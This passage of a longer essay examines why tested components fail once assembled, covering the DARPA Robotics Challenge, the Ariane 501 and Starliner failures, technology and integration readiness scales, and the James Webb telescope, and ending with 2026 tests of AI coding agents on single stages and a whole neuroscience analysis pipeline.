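The progress from the Trials to the Finals partly supports their view. In 18 months, the teams went from about four hours for eight separate tasks to one hour for a continuous run, and they stopped using the cords and ropes. But some of the improvement came from easier tasks, such as four stairs in place of a ladder.

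More contests would probably have reduced operator errors, bugs and breakdowns quickly, because teams can find these by repeating the same course. They might have improved the robots' performance in unfamiliar buildings much less. Teams at the Finals knew the type of door handle, valve and vehicle in advance, and most did not prepare for wide variations. In 2012 DARPA had said it would vary the details to discourage such narrow preparation, and a new series would have needed to vary them much more. Even the car races that the optimists had in mind ended 13 years before the public could hail a driverless taxi.

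### Humanoid robots in 2026

IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, can go through doors and sort objects at several stations automatically in tens of seconds, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. Its operators can leave it unattended for much of that time. In 2015, DRC-Hubo took nearly two minutes to get through a door with human help. IHMC began serious work on its autonomous software around 2016, so this improvement took about ten years.

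The door was only one of eight tasks at the Finals. Sorting requires some of the same abilities as the valve and plug tasks, but driving, getting out of a vehicle, using power tools and climbing stairs are different problems. The results also come from the robot's own developers. A test comparable to the Finals would have one robot do all eight tasks in a row, on a course set up by outsiders, with nobody locating objects for it.

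In 2015, the robots still could not find and identify objects without help, which they would need to do to complete a whole disaster-response job unaided. Alex's work at doors and sorting stations suggests that robots can now do this in at least some settings. Because integration lag starts only once the necessary components exist, the lag for the whole job may have begun only recently.

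## Ariane 501 and Starliner: flights that failed with tested parts

Rocket builders can't rehearse a launch the way teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge could practice on replicas of the course, so before a first flight they depend on tests of the parts and simulations of the whole. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019 both went wrong on their first trips toward orbit, after much testing of this kind. Official inquiries later identified the steps that led to each failure and the tests that would have exposed it.

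### Ariane 501: a proven part on a faster rocket

Ariane 5's first flight, number 501, ended on 4 June 1996 when the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference unit, which measures the rocket's motion and orientation and sends the data to the main computer.

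The unit was practically the same as the one on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked. Its alignment software, which found which way was down and north, was useful only before liftoff. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that, if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, engineers could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but its builders kept it, apparently because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

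The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The alignment function therefore produced a much larger value for a variable called horizontal bias, which depends on that velocity.
2. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds nothing above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
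3. The unit's specification required its processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
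5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

If horizontal bias had peaked at a hypothetical 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to velocity, it would have climbed toward 50,000 on Ariane 5, eliminating a margin that had been adequate on Ariane 4.

The software's designers knew that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three either could not grow too large or had a wide margin. This was true of horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data.

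### Why the backup unit did not help

A backup protects against random breakdowns, which rarely affect both units on the same flight. But Ariane 5's two units had identical hardware and software and measured the same motion, so a value that shut down one was almost certain to shut down the other.

The shutdown rule was also designed for random breakdowns, where a healthy processor can take over from a broken one. On flight 501, two physically sound units shut down because of an error in a calculation that no longer served any purpose. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error.

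### How the decisive test fell between two levels

The supplier tested the inertial unit under environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to produce, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against. Engineers could have run such a test on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

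The second chance came in simulations of complete flights, which included much of the real equipment. The engineers first planned to include the inertial units too, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units had already been qualified on their own, that the test signals would not be precise enough, that only a model could simulate certain breakdowns, and that the units ran on a one-millisecond cycle and the simulator on six. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid. But a system test also has to show that the parts work together, and the engineers could have checked precision separately.

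So the equipment tests left out the trajectory, and partly because the unit had passed them, it was left out of the system tests. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The European Space Agency then promised to use real equipment wherever possible and to make successive levels of testing overlap deliberately, according to its *Ariane 501* (1996).

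### Starliner's first flight: a wrong clock and a missing map

Boeing built Starliner under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On 20 December 2019 it took off without a crew on an Atlas V, a rocket built by United Launch Alliance (ULA). The rocket released it short of orbit, as planned. The capsule was supposed to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to reach orbit, but it didn't (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

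Starliner had set its mission clock from the rocket's. The rocket sets the correct time only in the final part of the countdown, but Starliner read the clock nearly 11 hours before launch, according to NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020). After separation, the capsule's software therefore skipped the engine burn because it calculated that the scheduled time had passed hours earlier. Radio trouble delayed ground controllers in commanding the burn. By the time they did, the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

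The missed burn led engineers to review the software for the rest of the flight, and they found a second error. Before reentry, Starliner discards its service module, which then fires its thrusters to get clear. The module's propulsion controller, based on a design from another program, needed one map of thrusters and valves for the joined spacecraft and another for the module flying alone. Boeing had included only the map for the joined spacecraft, so the service module could have hit the crew module after separation and damaged its heat shield.

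John Mulholland, Boeing's program manager, explained in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that the tests had missed this because the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster firings. Engineers had used an emulator, a simulated stand-in, which also lacked the correct map. By the time of the flight the controller was back in the lab, so engineers reran the sequence on it, found the error and sent the capsule a correction before reentry. NASA concluded that action from the ground had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases.

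### Testing in segments

Boeing tested the mission in "chunks," as Mulholland put it, because a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Aerospace America reported that Boeing sent electronics with Starliner's flight software to ULA in Denver for a joint launch test, but the test ended at the point where the capsule separates from the rocket. Mulholland said that continuing the test through the first burn would have revealed the clock error.

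Like any component test, a test of one segment starts from inputs the testers supply. If they start the test just after separation and give the capsule the correct time, they can check that it fires its engines on schedule, but they can't find out that it would have reached that point with the wrong time.

A joint NASA and Boeing team listed 61 corrective actions in March 2020 and finished in July with 80 recommendations. Burghardt counts 21 on testing and simulation, 10 on software requirements, 35 on processes and operations, seven on software fixes, and seven on hardware and recording knowledge. One called for an end-to-end test before every flight. NASA also committed to rechecking hazards at interfaces and establishing which data source was definitive for each interface.

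### The crewed flight of 2024

NASA and Boeing declared all the actions from the review complete in June 2021, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021). Stuck valves then delayed the second uncrewed flight. Starliner reached the station in 2022, but three service-module thrusters failed during the mission.

Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off in Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a test flight of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five service-module thrusters shut off and the capsule could no longer move forward. Troubleshooting restored four, and the capsule docked. NASA brought it back empty after 93 days, and the astronauts returned on SpaceX's Crew Dragon in March 2025.

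NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The table separates hardware faults from integration faults, using the findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026) and a later account, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026).

| Problem | Hardware fault | Integration fault |
|---|---|---|
| Five service-module thrusters shut off | Teflon valve seals swelled and restricted the propellant, because a defect left them poorly held in place | Thrusters got hotter than their qualified range, and the guidance system's firing requests added to the demands on them |
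| Seven of eight helium manifolds leaked | Seals degraded on contact with oxidizer, and some fitted poorly | None identified |
| One crew-module thruster failed during the return | Probably corrosion from leftover propellant | None identified |
| The burn to leave orbit lacked required backups | None identified | The propulsion system could not tolerate two faults, a flaw that dated from early development |

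The thruster failure involved both hardware and software. Heat partly vaporized the oxidizer and worsened the swelling of the seals, but the thrusters did not physically break, according to Emily B. The pressure in their combustion chambers crossed limits set in the software, so the control system stopped using them.

Unlike the wrong clock, the heat was a known problem. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualification limits, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, and NASA later accepted the risk without resolving it. The investigation named three root causes: inadequate systems engineering and integration at Boeing, NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, and a culture of wanting two successful providers. A passage quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner* links the hands-off approach to gaps in end-to-end verification and interface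 management.

NASA and Boeing said in their latest update, on 28 September 2026, that Boeing had added thermal barriers and parts that carry heat away, and had changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. Thrusters ran about 100°F cooler in ground tests of the new design. An uncrewed flight in December or January will test the changes in space, and a crew could fly in mid-2028 with redesigned valves, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). The crewed flight would come about eight and a half years after the first uncrewed flight, but not all of that delay is integration lag, because part of it comes from redesigning faulty hardware.

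### Assumptions that nobody checked from both sides

Ariane's inertial unit met its specification, including the instruction to shut down. Its software worked only if horizontal velocity stayed low for the first 40 seconds, and the main computer treated every message from the unit as flight data. The unit's specification didn't state the velocity limit, so Ariane 5's engineers had no limit to check their trajectory against. People working on either side of the interface could do their jobs correctly without discovering the incompatibility.

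Starliner's clock fault is a less pure example, because NASA classed it as a coding error. The capsule should have waited for the final countdown before reading the rocket's clock. But the rocket's clock worked as intended, and the capsule's software had passed its tests. Neither side could see the timing fault by examining only its own part.

A simple formula shows how far a component test carries over to the assembled system:

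success inside the system = c × p + (1 − c) × u

Here p is the success rate in the tests, c is the share of real conditions that the tests covered, and u is the success rate in all other conditions, which nobody has measured. If a part succeeds in 99.9% of its tests and the tests cover 90% of real conditions, its success rate inside the system could be from about 90% to 99.9%. More tests of the same kind make the estimate of p more precise but don't increase c or measure u. For horizontal velocity on Ariane 5, c was close to zero, however many times the unit had flown on Ariane 4.

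### The case for end-to-end tests

In an end-to-end test, each part receives what the others actually produce, so the test covers conditions that nobody thought to list. But the test has to use the real parts and run for the full length of the job. Each of the main tests before the two flights failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Test | What it included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
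| Ariane's inertial unit alone | The real unit under harsh conditions | Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Simulations of Ariane 5's whole flight | The trajectory and much of the real equipment | The real inertial units |
| Starliner's joint launch test | Electronics with the capsule's flight software | Everything after separation |
| Starliner's service-module disposal | The disposal software | The real propulsion controller |

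A 25-hour run of Starliner's software would have caught the error in the mission clock, but not the missing thruster map if Boeing had used the same emulator.

Long tests are also expensive, and a team can run only a few, so they can't replace component tests that quickly cover thousands of conditions. They are most valuable when a part is used in a new setting, as the inertial unit and the propulsion controller were.

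Even a fully realistic test helps only if people act on the results. Starliner's flights in 2019 and 2022 used the real vehicle in space, and thrusters failed on both. NASA put a crew on the next flight. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in 2026 that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or accepted a problem as unexplained.

### Are these cases only obvious in hindsight?

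After a failure, investigators can nearly always find a test that would have prevented it. Mulholland said that hindsight had uncovered some of Starliner's issues and that the team had not tried to take shortcuts. Lions acknowledges that reviewers had dealt with thousands of potential problems on Ariane 5, and that this type of design error is hard to detect.

The objection is weaker against the explanation of how the failures happened. Investigators reproduced Ariane's failure in simulation. On Starliner, engineers ran the test that Boeing had skipped and found the missing map before it did any damage. They were searching because another error had already surfaced, but they didn't know what they would find.

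The objection applies much more strongly to any estimate of how often this happens. Suppose two programs lose a vehicle because they skipped a full-length test. The risk from skipping it is 0.2% if 1,000 programs skipped it, but 50% if only four did. In both cases, the public reads two inquiry reports that blame a missing test.

Successful flights don't get such reports. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never suffered this failure. Crew Dragon, developed under the same NASA program as Starliner, has carried crews to the station since 2020. Estimating a failure rate or a typical delay requires records from many programs, including successful ones.

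## Do technology readiness levels predict program delays?

*Technology readiness levels* (TRLs) are a nine-step scale of how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. US agencies use the scale to rate the new technologies in their large programs. The records cover many programs, including successful ones, and researchers have compared the ratings with the delays that followed. Programs that start with low levels tend to run late. High levels are a less reliable sign that a program will finish on time, because engineers rate each technology separately, and a program can lose years putting finished technologies together.

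### What levels 6 and 7 require

Stan Sadin introduced the technology readiness scale at NASA around 1974 with seven levels, and it has had nine since the 1990s, according to *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, adopted the scale in a study of weapons and commercial products. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) explains the levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. The table pairs that example with shortened definitions from *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007).

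| Level | What engineers have shown | The radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Basic principles, then a concept | An idea |
| 3 | Proof of the critical function | Studies and tests of elements such as a circuit |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | No example |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Hand-built elements work when wired together on plywood |
| 6 | A model or prototype works in a relevant environment | A generic model works in a laboratory |
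| 7 | A prototype works in the real environment | A near-final radio works on a substitute aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit with the equipment around it |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in real missions | The radio works through several test missions |

A *relevant* environment reproduces the conditions that matter most, such as vacuum and extreme cold for a satellite part. Level 6 requires a working prototype under such conditions, and level 7 requires a prototype close to its final form in the environment where it will operate. For satellites, GAO accepts level 6 as mature because a demonstration in space is difficult before launch.

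Neither level requires the radio to work with the other equipment in its own aircraft. That test comes at level 8. A program can therefore start with every technology at level 7 without having tested any of the interfaces between them.

The rating also covers only *critical* technologies, which GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines as those a system needs that are either new or used in a new way. A familiar part in a new setting, like Ariane 5's inertial unit, qualifies, but it gets rated only if somebody notices that the setting has changed. An upgraded part also loses its old rating. For example, a new engine on a reusable launch vehicle starts over at a lower level, according to the National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*.

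Heder (2017) found that the scale lost much of its precision as it spread beyond space programs, and that many fields that the European Union funds don't have their own definitions of the levels.

The 2020 guide warns that a readiness assessment does not measure a program's ability to meet its cost or schedule goals. The case for using the scale to predict delays therefore depends on studies of what happened to programs that started at different levels.

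### GAO's 23 technologies

Between March 1998 and June 1999, GAO examined 23 technologies that had entered products. Nineteen came from five US weapon programs, three from Ford and one from the satellite builder Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology to rate how mature it had been when it entered the product, and their ratings ranged from level 2 to level 9.

Programs whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 at the start met their cost, schedule and performance requirements, or were on course to meet them. Programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. GAO gave figures for four products:

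| Product | Levels of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche, an Army helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT, an Army anti-tank weapon | 2 and 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | none | none |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only four products. If maturity had nothing to do with overruns, the two immature products would still be the two late ones by chance one time in six. Both late products are also Army weapons and both on-time ones are commercial, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of maturity from the many other differences between the Army and a car company.

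The way GAO chose and rated the cases also favored its conclusion. It picked the companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly. The managers who supplied the ratings already knew how their programs were going, and could easily have remembered a technology as immature after it had caused two years of trouble. GAO notes that Comanche's overruns had other causes, including changes in its scope and funding.

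Three of the weapon programs were too new to have reportable results. Two of them, the Virginia-class submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, were within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates, and GAO presented both as examples of good practice. The Navy commissioned the first submarine in 2004. The amphibious vehicle, later renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, broke down far too often in tests, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2011. Its early record on key technologies did not predict how unreliable the assembled vehicle would be.

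Even where mature technologies did lead to a punctual product, the program's schedule left out some of the development time. Ford began work on voice-activated controls in 1983, linked them to a particular car in 1993, brought them to level 8 in 1995 and sold them in the 1999 Jaguar. The car program had no delay because Ford did not start its schedule until the technology was ready. Program managers have good reason to prefer this, since it costs much less to keep a research team waiting for a result than a half-built weapon. But any estimate of how long a technology takes to reach customers has to include the earlier years.

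### Delays on 28 NASA programs

Dubos, Saleh and Braun had a larger sample, 28 NASA programs, and measured how far each one overran its first schedule:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate

They gave each program a single TRL by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by each component's share of the cost, and rounding down. The last column of the table applies their averages to a program planned for five years.

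| TRL at the start | Average slippage | Average length of a five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

They fitted a curve to these averages:

average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, each extra level cuts the expected slippage by about 43%. The observed averages are less regular, with most of the improvement between levels 5 and 6 and almost none between 6 and 7. With about six programs per level, a single program that overran by 120% would add 20 percentage points to its level's average, so the exact pattern means little.

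The curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the five averages, but fitting five averages is much easier than fitting 28 individual programs. At every level, including 4 and 5, at least one program finished almost on time, while the worst overruns were about two and a half times the average. Dubos and colleagues suspected that the low-level programs that finished almost on time had allowed plenty of time from the start, but they lacked the data to check. If so, slippage partly measures how optimistic the first estimate was. Two programs that take equally long can have very different slippage if one allowed more time in its original schedule.

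They advise planning with a margin. For a program that starts at level 6, they calculate that adding 43% to the schedule gives an 80% chance of finishing on time, so a five-year plan would become just over seven years. They had to assume that slippage follows a bell curve because there were too few programs to test this.

Averaging the levels is another weak point. TRLs are ranks, and the step from 3 to 4 may take far more or less work than the step from 7 to 8. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, warns that operations such as averaging therefore introduce errors. A spacecraft with every component at level 6 has the same average as one with half its budget in components at level 3 and half in components at level 9, although the second has much more left to invent. Conrow also discusses the claims about schedule risk and the choice of probability distributions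 in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011).

Weighting by cost also assumes that cheap components rarely delay a program. This is doubtful, because a spacecraft cannot launch without them. Dubos and Saleh later treated a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and studied how its schedule depends on the number of instruments and the mix of their readiness levels. This comes closer to measuring integration, since each added instrument brings more interfaces.

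Despite these problems, the NASA study is better evidence than GAO's because it covers more programs, all from one agency, and gives a numerical outcome for each. In that study, programs that started at level 4 or 5 had roughly three times the average overrun of those that started at 6 or 7, but the level alone is a poor predictor of any one program's overrun.

### Fast-track weapon programs since 2018

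In 1999 GAO recommended that the Pentagon wait for roughly level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. The Pentagon's fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, is supposed to deliver a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programs (45%) that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 still started with immature technologies, meaning level 6 or below, and some had technologies at level 3 or 4.

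Several fast-track programs are now late. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines expects to deliver its first usable capability 14 years after it joined the fast track. Two hypersonic missile programs with immature technologies have delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with its critical technologies at readiness level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

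The F-15EX also had the advantage of being a new version of a fighter that first flew in 1972. Programs with mature technologies are often less ambitious, and would probably finish sooner even if technology maturity itself had no effect. A fair test would compare the 18 programs with the other 22 after adjusting for each program's difficulty. The 45% figure measures how often the Pentagon takes the risk, not how many years the risk adds.

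The figure may also be too low. Since 2018, 11 programs have started on the fast track without identifying any critical technologies, so there was nothing to rate. The Army identified the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle seven years after the program joined the fast track, and several turned out to be immature.

Some of the largest failures in GAO's 2026 assessment had different causes. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two after years of design changes. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. GAO had earlier faulted that program for leaving out user feedback.

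### A scale for interfaces

The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999, shows what a separate rating for each technology leaves out. Two technologies that had each passed its own evaluation used different units, one metric and one English, and the mismatch contributed to the loss. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, use the case to argue that interfaces need a scale of their own. Their *integration readiness level* (IRL) rates each connection between two technologies:

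| IRL | What engineers have established about the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have identified the interface and chosen a medium for it |
| 2 | Each technology can influence the other through it |
| 3 | The two share a common language and can exchange readable data |
| 4 | They can check that the data received matches the data sent |
| 5 | They can start, manage and end the connection |
| 6 | The technologies can translate and structure data for its purpose, with units labeled |
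| 7 | The connection meets its requirements for performance and reliability |
| 8 | It has passed a demonstration within the system |
| 9 | It has worked in real missions |

According to Sauser and colleagues, many failed integrations stop at level 3 because engineers assume that two technologies are fully integrated once they can exchange data. The orbiter's data exchange worked in that sense, but a level 6 assessment would have included checking the units.

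Sauser's group earlier tried the scale on four cases, including the orbiter and Ariane 5, and reported that it would have exposed the weak integration during development. But they knew how each case had ended, whereas an assessor in 1995 would have had to suspect the connection between Ariane's inertial unit and its main computer, which had worked for years on Ariane 4.

Sauser and colleagues then combine both scales into one number for the whole system, the *system readiness level* (SRL). The calculation has four steps:

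1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Call the results T and I.
2. Set I to 1 for each technology's connection with itself, and to 0 where two technologies have no connection.
3. For each technology i, multiply the T of every technology by its connection to i, add the results, and divide by nᵢ, the number of connections that i has, counting the one with itself.
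4. Average these scores over all n technologies.

In symbols:

SRLᵢ = (Iᵢ₁T₁ + Iᵢ₂T₂ + … + IᵢₙTₙ) / nᵢ

SRL = (SRL₁ + SRL₂ + … + SRLₙ) / n

For two connected technologies at the same level, this reduces to T(1 + I)/2. If both have reached TRL 9 but engineers have only just identified the interface between them (IRL 1), the system scores 1 × (1 + 1/9)/2, or 0.56. Two technologies at TRL 6 with a perfect interface (IRL 9) score 6/9 × (1 + 1)/2, or 0.67.

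The second system is only an arithmetic illustration, since an interface can't reach IRL 9 until its technologies have reached TRL 9. But with a more plausible IRL of 7, it would still score 0.59. Averaging TRLs alone would put the first system far ahead, at 9 against 6, so the new score at least reflects the fact that nobody has connected the first system's parts.

The scores for individual technologies may be more useful than the score for the whole system. Sauser and colleagues work through an example of a Navy system with 20 technologies and made-up ratings. The system scores 0.76, but one technology at TRL 9 scores only 0.58 because both of its connections are at IRL 5. A manager who looked only at its TRL would have seen no reason to spend more on it.

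### Can anyone multiply ranks?

Edouard Kujawski, a systems engineer then at the Naval Postgraduate School, which had funded some of the work, fiercely criticized the arithmetic. In *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, Kujawski (2010) points out that TRLs and IRLs only rank maturity, so being at level 6 of 9 doesn't mean a technology is two-thirds finished. Multiplying these levels gives results that depend on which numbers were chosen to label them.

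In the two-technology example, renumbering the levels without changing their order could give level 6 a value of 0.40 instead of 0.67. The pair at TRL 6 with the perfect interface would then score 0.40, below the 0.56 of the pair at TRL 9. This would reverse the ranking of the two systems even though neither had changed.

Kujawski's example has three technologies, at TRL 9, 6 and 6. The first and second are connected at IRL 1, and the second and third at IRL 7. The system scores 0.52. Adding a perfect connection between the first and third raises the score to 0.58, even though the IRL 1 connection has not improved. The third technology's own score rises to 0.73, higher than its normalized TRL of 0.67.

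Averaging can also hide an immature interface in a larger system. Suppose ten technologies at TRL 9 are connected in a chain, with eight of the nine interfaces at IRL 9 and one at IRL 1. The system scores 0.94, even though the whole chain depends on the interface at IRL 1. In the bands that Sauser and colleagues propose, a score of 0.90 or higher corresponds to a system in operation.

Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL instead of an average. The chain would then be rated (9, 1), which draws attention to the broken link, but the rating would be the same whether one interface was weak or twenty were. A table counting the technologies and interfaces at each level would also avoid the false arithmetic. Kujawski concedes that neither method predicts cost or delay.

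Sauser and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They compared the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also turns ranks into numbers, and said that it should track one system over time rather than compare different systems. They also admitted that such measures had outpaced the evidence for them. Kujawski answered that grade averages do not multiply grades, and that a project should not proceed on a high average if one critical technology is failing.

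Sauser replied by email that there were equally good counterarguments and that the index was working well for customers, and he offered to put Kujawski in touch with them. Kujawski says he never received the contact details. Satisfied customers would show that managers found the index useful, but even a score with bad arithmetic may be useful if it makes managers discuss interfaces. Showing that the index predicts delays would require recording scores early in many programs and comparing them with later delays, as Dubos and colleagues did for TRLs.

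The practice continued despite the dispute. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) complained that several major defense programs had adopted the index without enough scrutiny. Ross later proposed a revised version that also includes manufacturing readiness. In a January 2026 conference talk, Popovich (2026), who works on spacecraft at Northrop Grumman, was still asking whether the SRL and IRL could convey the maturity of a complex system better than the TRL.

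Kujawski objects to the multiplication, so there is still a case for rating interfaces in some form. A list of connections with an honest rating for each would provide most of the benefit without the false precision.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope closely followed the advice about mature technologies and still launched more than seven years late. It needed ten new technologies, including lightweight beryllium mirrors, infrared detectors and a thin sunshield membrane. In January 2007, outside reviewers judged nine of them to be at level 6. The tenth, a cooler for one of the instruments, passed that April, more than a year before NASA formally committed to building the telescope.

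| When NASA set the plan | Planned launch | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | June 2014 | $5.0 billion |
| 2011 | October 2018 | $8.8 billion |
| 2018 | March 2021 | $9.7 billion |
| Actual launch | December 2021 | about $9.7 billion |

The cost grew about 95% from the 2009 baseline, close to the 101% for Comanche, which had started with technologies at levels 3 to 5.

The first and longest delay, of 52 months, had little to do with integrating the parts. An independent panel in 2010 blamed poor budgeting and program management rather than technical performance. NASA had approved a budget with too little money in reserve, so it had to postpone work when problems came up. The cooler also took much longer to build than planned, despite its technology readiness rating.

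The next 29 months of delay came mostly from assembly and testing. In 2018 a review board led by Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive, listed the causes as human error, faults embedded in the hardware, inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the system's complexity. Technicians had cleaned propulsion valves with the wrong solvent. A wiring mistake had applied too much voltage to some sensors. Fasteners on the sunshield's cover had come loose when engineers exposed the spacecraft to simulated launch noise. The board estimated that such errors had cost about $600 million and delayed the program by a year and a half.

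None of these faults involved the performance of the ten technologies. The 2007 reviewers had assessed the sunshield's membrane, but the later problems came from folding, fastening and unfolding five layers of it, each about the size of a tennis court. Even perfect IRLs might have missed the solvent and wiring problems, because those were workmanship errors rather than gaps in the design. The pandemic contributed to the last nine months of delay.

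About a third of the 90-month delay arose in assembly and testing, if all 29 months count. That share is only a rough estimate of the delay caused by integration, because early funding shortages can also lead to rushed work later in a program.

Webb's delay was longer than the NASA study would have suggested. In early 2007, NASA planned to launch the telescope in 2013, about six and a half years later. Adding the study's 43% margin for level 6 would have moved the launch to 2016. The launch actually came almost 15 years after early 2007, an overrun of about 130%. The worst case on the curve that Dubos and colleagues fitted for level 6 is about 67%. The comparison is loose because they counted from the start of each program, and Webb's had started years before 2007. But Webb also had more steps to get right than most of the 28 programs because it had to unfold itself in space. NASA counted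 344 points at which one failure could have ruined the mission.

The technologies that the reviewers passed in 2007 all worked in orbit. The telescope unfolded within two weeks of launch, and its images were sharper than NASA had required. The long testing also helped, because it exposed the loose fasteners in a test chamber in California, where technicians could replace them. The telescope now orbits about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, where no crew could have reached it for a repair.

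## AI agents tested on single stages and on the whole workflow

Testing an AI agent on a complete job is much cheaper than launching a rocket, so researchers can repeat the test many times. In 2026 several groups tested the same agents on separate stages and on the whole workflow. Two of the groups also used *gold inputs*, correct intermediate results that testers insert into a workflow to find which stage causes a failure.

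### Seven stages of a fruit-fly experiment

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write the software for analyzing a fruit-fly experiment in which biologists use light to disturb chosen neurons and film how the flies walk. Turning the video into a scientific result requires seven pieces of software, some of which would take a specialist days or months to write. An agent passed a stage if its software did about as well as the scientists' own.

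The agents ran on two models, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. A model acts through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, with three trials per test. In the whole-pipeline runs, the agent got the instructions for all seven stages at once and had to build on its own earlier results.

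| Stage | Job | Passed alone | Passed in the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow each fly through the video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Registration | Convert positions to a common coordinate system | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Keypoint tracking | Locate 21 points on each fly | reliably | 1 of 3 |
| Feature computation | Calculate measures of behavior | reliably | not scored |
| Walking classification | Mark the frames in which a fly walks forward | reliably | 2 of 3 |
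| Gait segmentation | Work out when each leg is on the ground | 0 of 3 | not scored |
| Statistical comparison | Test whether the light changed how long legs stay on the ground | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Integration caused only part of the failure, because the agents also failed at two stages when these were tested alone. Every combination of model and harness failed at body tracking, in all 12 trials. The agents had no answer key or score to work toward, so they had to judge their own results. They often looked at images of their output but rarely fixed the problems. In six of the eight trials where they made more than one version, they submitted a version that was worse than their best.

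Two stages scored zero, so the product estimate is zero. The whole pipeline also never succeeded, so the composition gap is zero and can't be used to detect other problems. The separate stage scores are more informative.

The agent did worse at keypoint tracking and walking classification when they were part of the long task, with average scores falling by about half. Registration went from two passes to none, but its average score barely changed (1.93 to 1.92), so that drop may mean little. Horstmann and colleagues graded all three stages independently of the agent's earlier results, so bad inputs can't explain the decline.

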